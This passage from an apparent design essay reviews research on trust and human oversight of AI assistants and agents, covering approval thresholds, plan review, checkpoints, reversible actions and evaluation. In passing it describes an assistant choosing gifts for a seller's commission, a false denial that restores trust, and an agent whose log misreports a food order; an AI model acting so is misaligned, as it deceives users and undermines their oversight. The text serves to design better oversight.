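Research on people suggests that designers should treat failures of integrity separately from failures of competence. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), whom Chu and Huang cite, compared apologies with denials after both kinds of violation. If the assistant misreads a calendar, a correction can show that it now reads calendars properly. If it chose a present because the seller paid a commission, buying a different present doesn't remove the reason for the first choice. Removing the commission and letting someone outside the company confirm the change would warrant more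 trust, and Manzini and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence. Since a false denial might also restore trust, designers shouldn't count recovered trust as success.

### Controlling what an agent does

The usual proposal for reducing approval fatigue is to ask only about actions with serious or irreversible consequences. A simple rule would be to ask when:

*p × L × q > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the cost of the mistake after any refund or correction, *q* is the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption takes £0.10 worth of her time. If moving a reminder is wrong 2% of the time and a mistake costs £1 to fix, asking saves at most £0.02. A non-refundable £90 present that is wrong 5% of the time has an expected loss of £4.50. Even if she catches only 14% of mistakes, as Anthropic's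 testers did with dangerous commands, asking about the present saves about £0.63.

The rule also shows why asking less often may help. Fewer questions should raise *q* if people read each one more carefully, but designers can't assume they will.

Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, already asks for approval before irreversible actions. Their experiments tested how well people found errors, not whether these approvals prevented harm. In the closest test of basing approval on consequences, Yan's experiment, advance rules about consequences did badly, according to Salerno and colleagues. This may be because people can't foresee the actions an agent will take. Designers might do better to supply the rules themselves, for example by always asking before a payment that can't be refunded, but that is still a proposal.

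Plan review lets users correct a misunderstanding before the assistant acts on it. The birthday plan might show that the assistant means to buy perfume, which the user's mother can't wear. Users of coding agents reject plans much more often than single actions, but the evidence that reviewing plans improves trust is poor. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He et al. in which involving people in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. Villavicencio and colleagues describe another study by He et al., in which showing people the steps of a model's workflow made them more critical but overloaded them, and the team's performance didn't improve. A short plan that lists the assistant's assumptions might avoid the overload.

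Designers can also add checkpoints where users confirm the work partway through a job. According to Salerno and colleagues, Zhou et al. tried this with 48 people, who preferred it to confirming only at the end. But people can prefer designs that don't help them catch mistakes.

Magentic-UI's users could take over the browser at any point, but this helps only if they notice a problem. Stopping also has to be safe. If a user interrupts the assistant after it has cancelled one restaurant booking and before it has made another, she has no table. The assistant could make the new booking first, and show her what it has finished, what it has half done and what she can still undo. These are sensible engineering choices, but the studies of Magentic-UI didn't test them.

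Designers should let users specify what a refusal covers. Suppose a user refuses to let the assistant buy an £80 scarf from a particular shop. She may dislike the shop, the scarf or the idea of giving clothes. An assistant that interprets her refusal too narrowly may order the same scarf elsewhere, while one that interprets it too broadly may give up on presents altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. The assistant might offer "not from this shop", "not this scarf" and "no clothes", and apply her choice for the rest of the job.

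Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Yet some proposed systems come close to doing this, such as Hedwig, by Shukla et al., which learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for more input. After a week of careless approvals, such a system could infer that its user no longer wants to be asked. Salerno and colleagues base their recommendations on interviews and a survey, and haven't compared designs that follow them with designs that don't.

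### Where good designs conflict

To arrange the dinner well, the assistant has to know who has a nut allergy, who no longer speaks to whom, and when six people are free. In the relational view, the criteria for responsivity include both having the right information and protecting privacy. These can conflict here, because five of the relatives may never have agreed to let the assistant read their calendars. An assistant that remembers more can also misuse more, and it may hold its user to old habits, as in Yang's experiments. A designer can reduce the conflict by having the assistant ask relatives for free evenings instead of full calendars, and delete the details after the dinner. The assistant will then have to ask again next year, which is less responsive but gives the user a chance to say what has changed.

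A smooth interaction can also remove cues to check. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) found that people who checked an agent's work by reading its explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked its information sources, but found the process more seamless. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between trust and seamlessness. It also found that expertise reduces over-reliance, which is awkward for a product designed to appeal to people who know little about the task. A designer who measures only how quickly users finish will tend to remove the pauses in which users might have noticed a mistake.

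But friction annoys users and may drive them away. All three of Bo and colleagues' designs made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate. Bo and colleagues didn't measure whether people would stop using such an assistant, but friction can't protect users who switch to one that never interrupts them. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to leave out even useful friction, unless its rivals have to include it too.

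### Choices that all three views support

Making actions reversible wherever possible is the best-supported choice on all three views. For example, an assistant arranging a user's dinner with her mother could book a table with free cancellation, buy from shops that accept returns, and wait an hour before placing an order. On the human-automation view, this lets a distrustful user see how well the assistant does with little risk. On the human-human view, it gives the assistant's developer a way to make amends with little burden on the user. On the relational view, it lets the user change the plan if her mother would rather have lunch. Reversibility also makes most approval requests unnecessary, so the user can give more attention to the few that remain. However, refundable bookings often cost more, and some shops don't take returns.

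On each of these views, users should also see what happened, not only the assistant's account of it. An agent's log can be wrong, as it was for the food order in the Magentic-UI study, so the birthday assistant should show the restaurant's confirmation next to its summary. The confirmation gives the user evidence of the assistant's performance and honesty, and a record they can both refer to when the plan changes.

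Finally, designers should judge a feature by how many wrong actions it stops and how many right ones it blocks. Under all three accounts, ratings of trust and satisfaction can't replace these counts. In the dinner example, a developer could plant a wrong date in some test jobs and a change of plan in others, then record whether users caught the wrong date and whether the assistant followed the new plan. The test should run for weeks, because people may stop noticing a warning after a few days.
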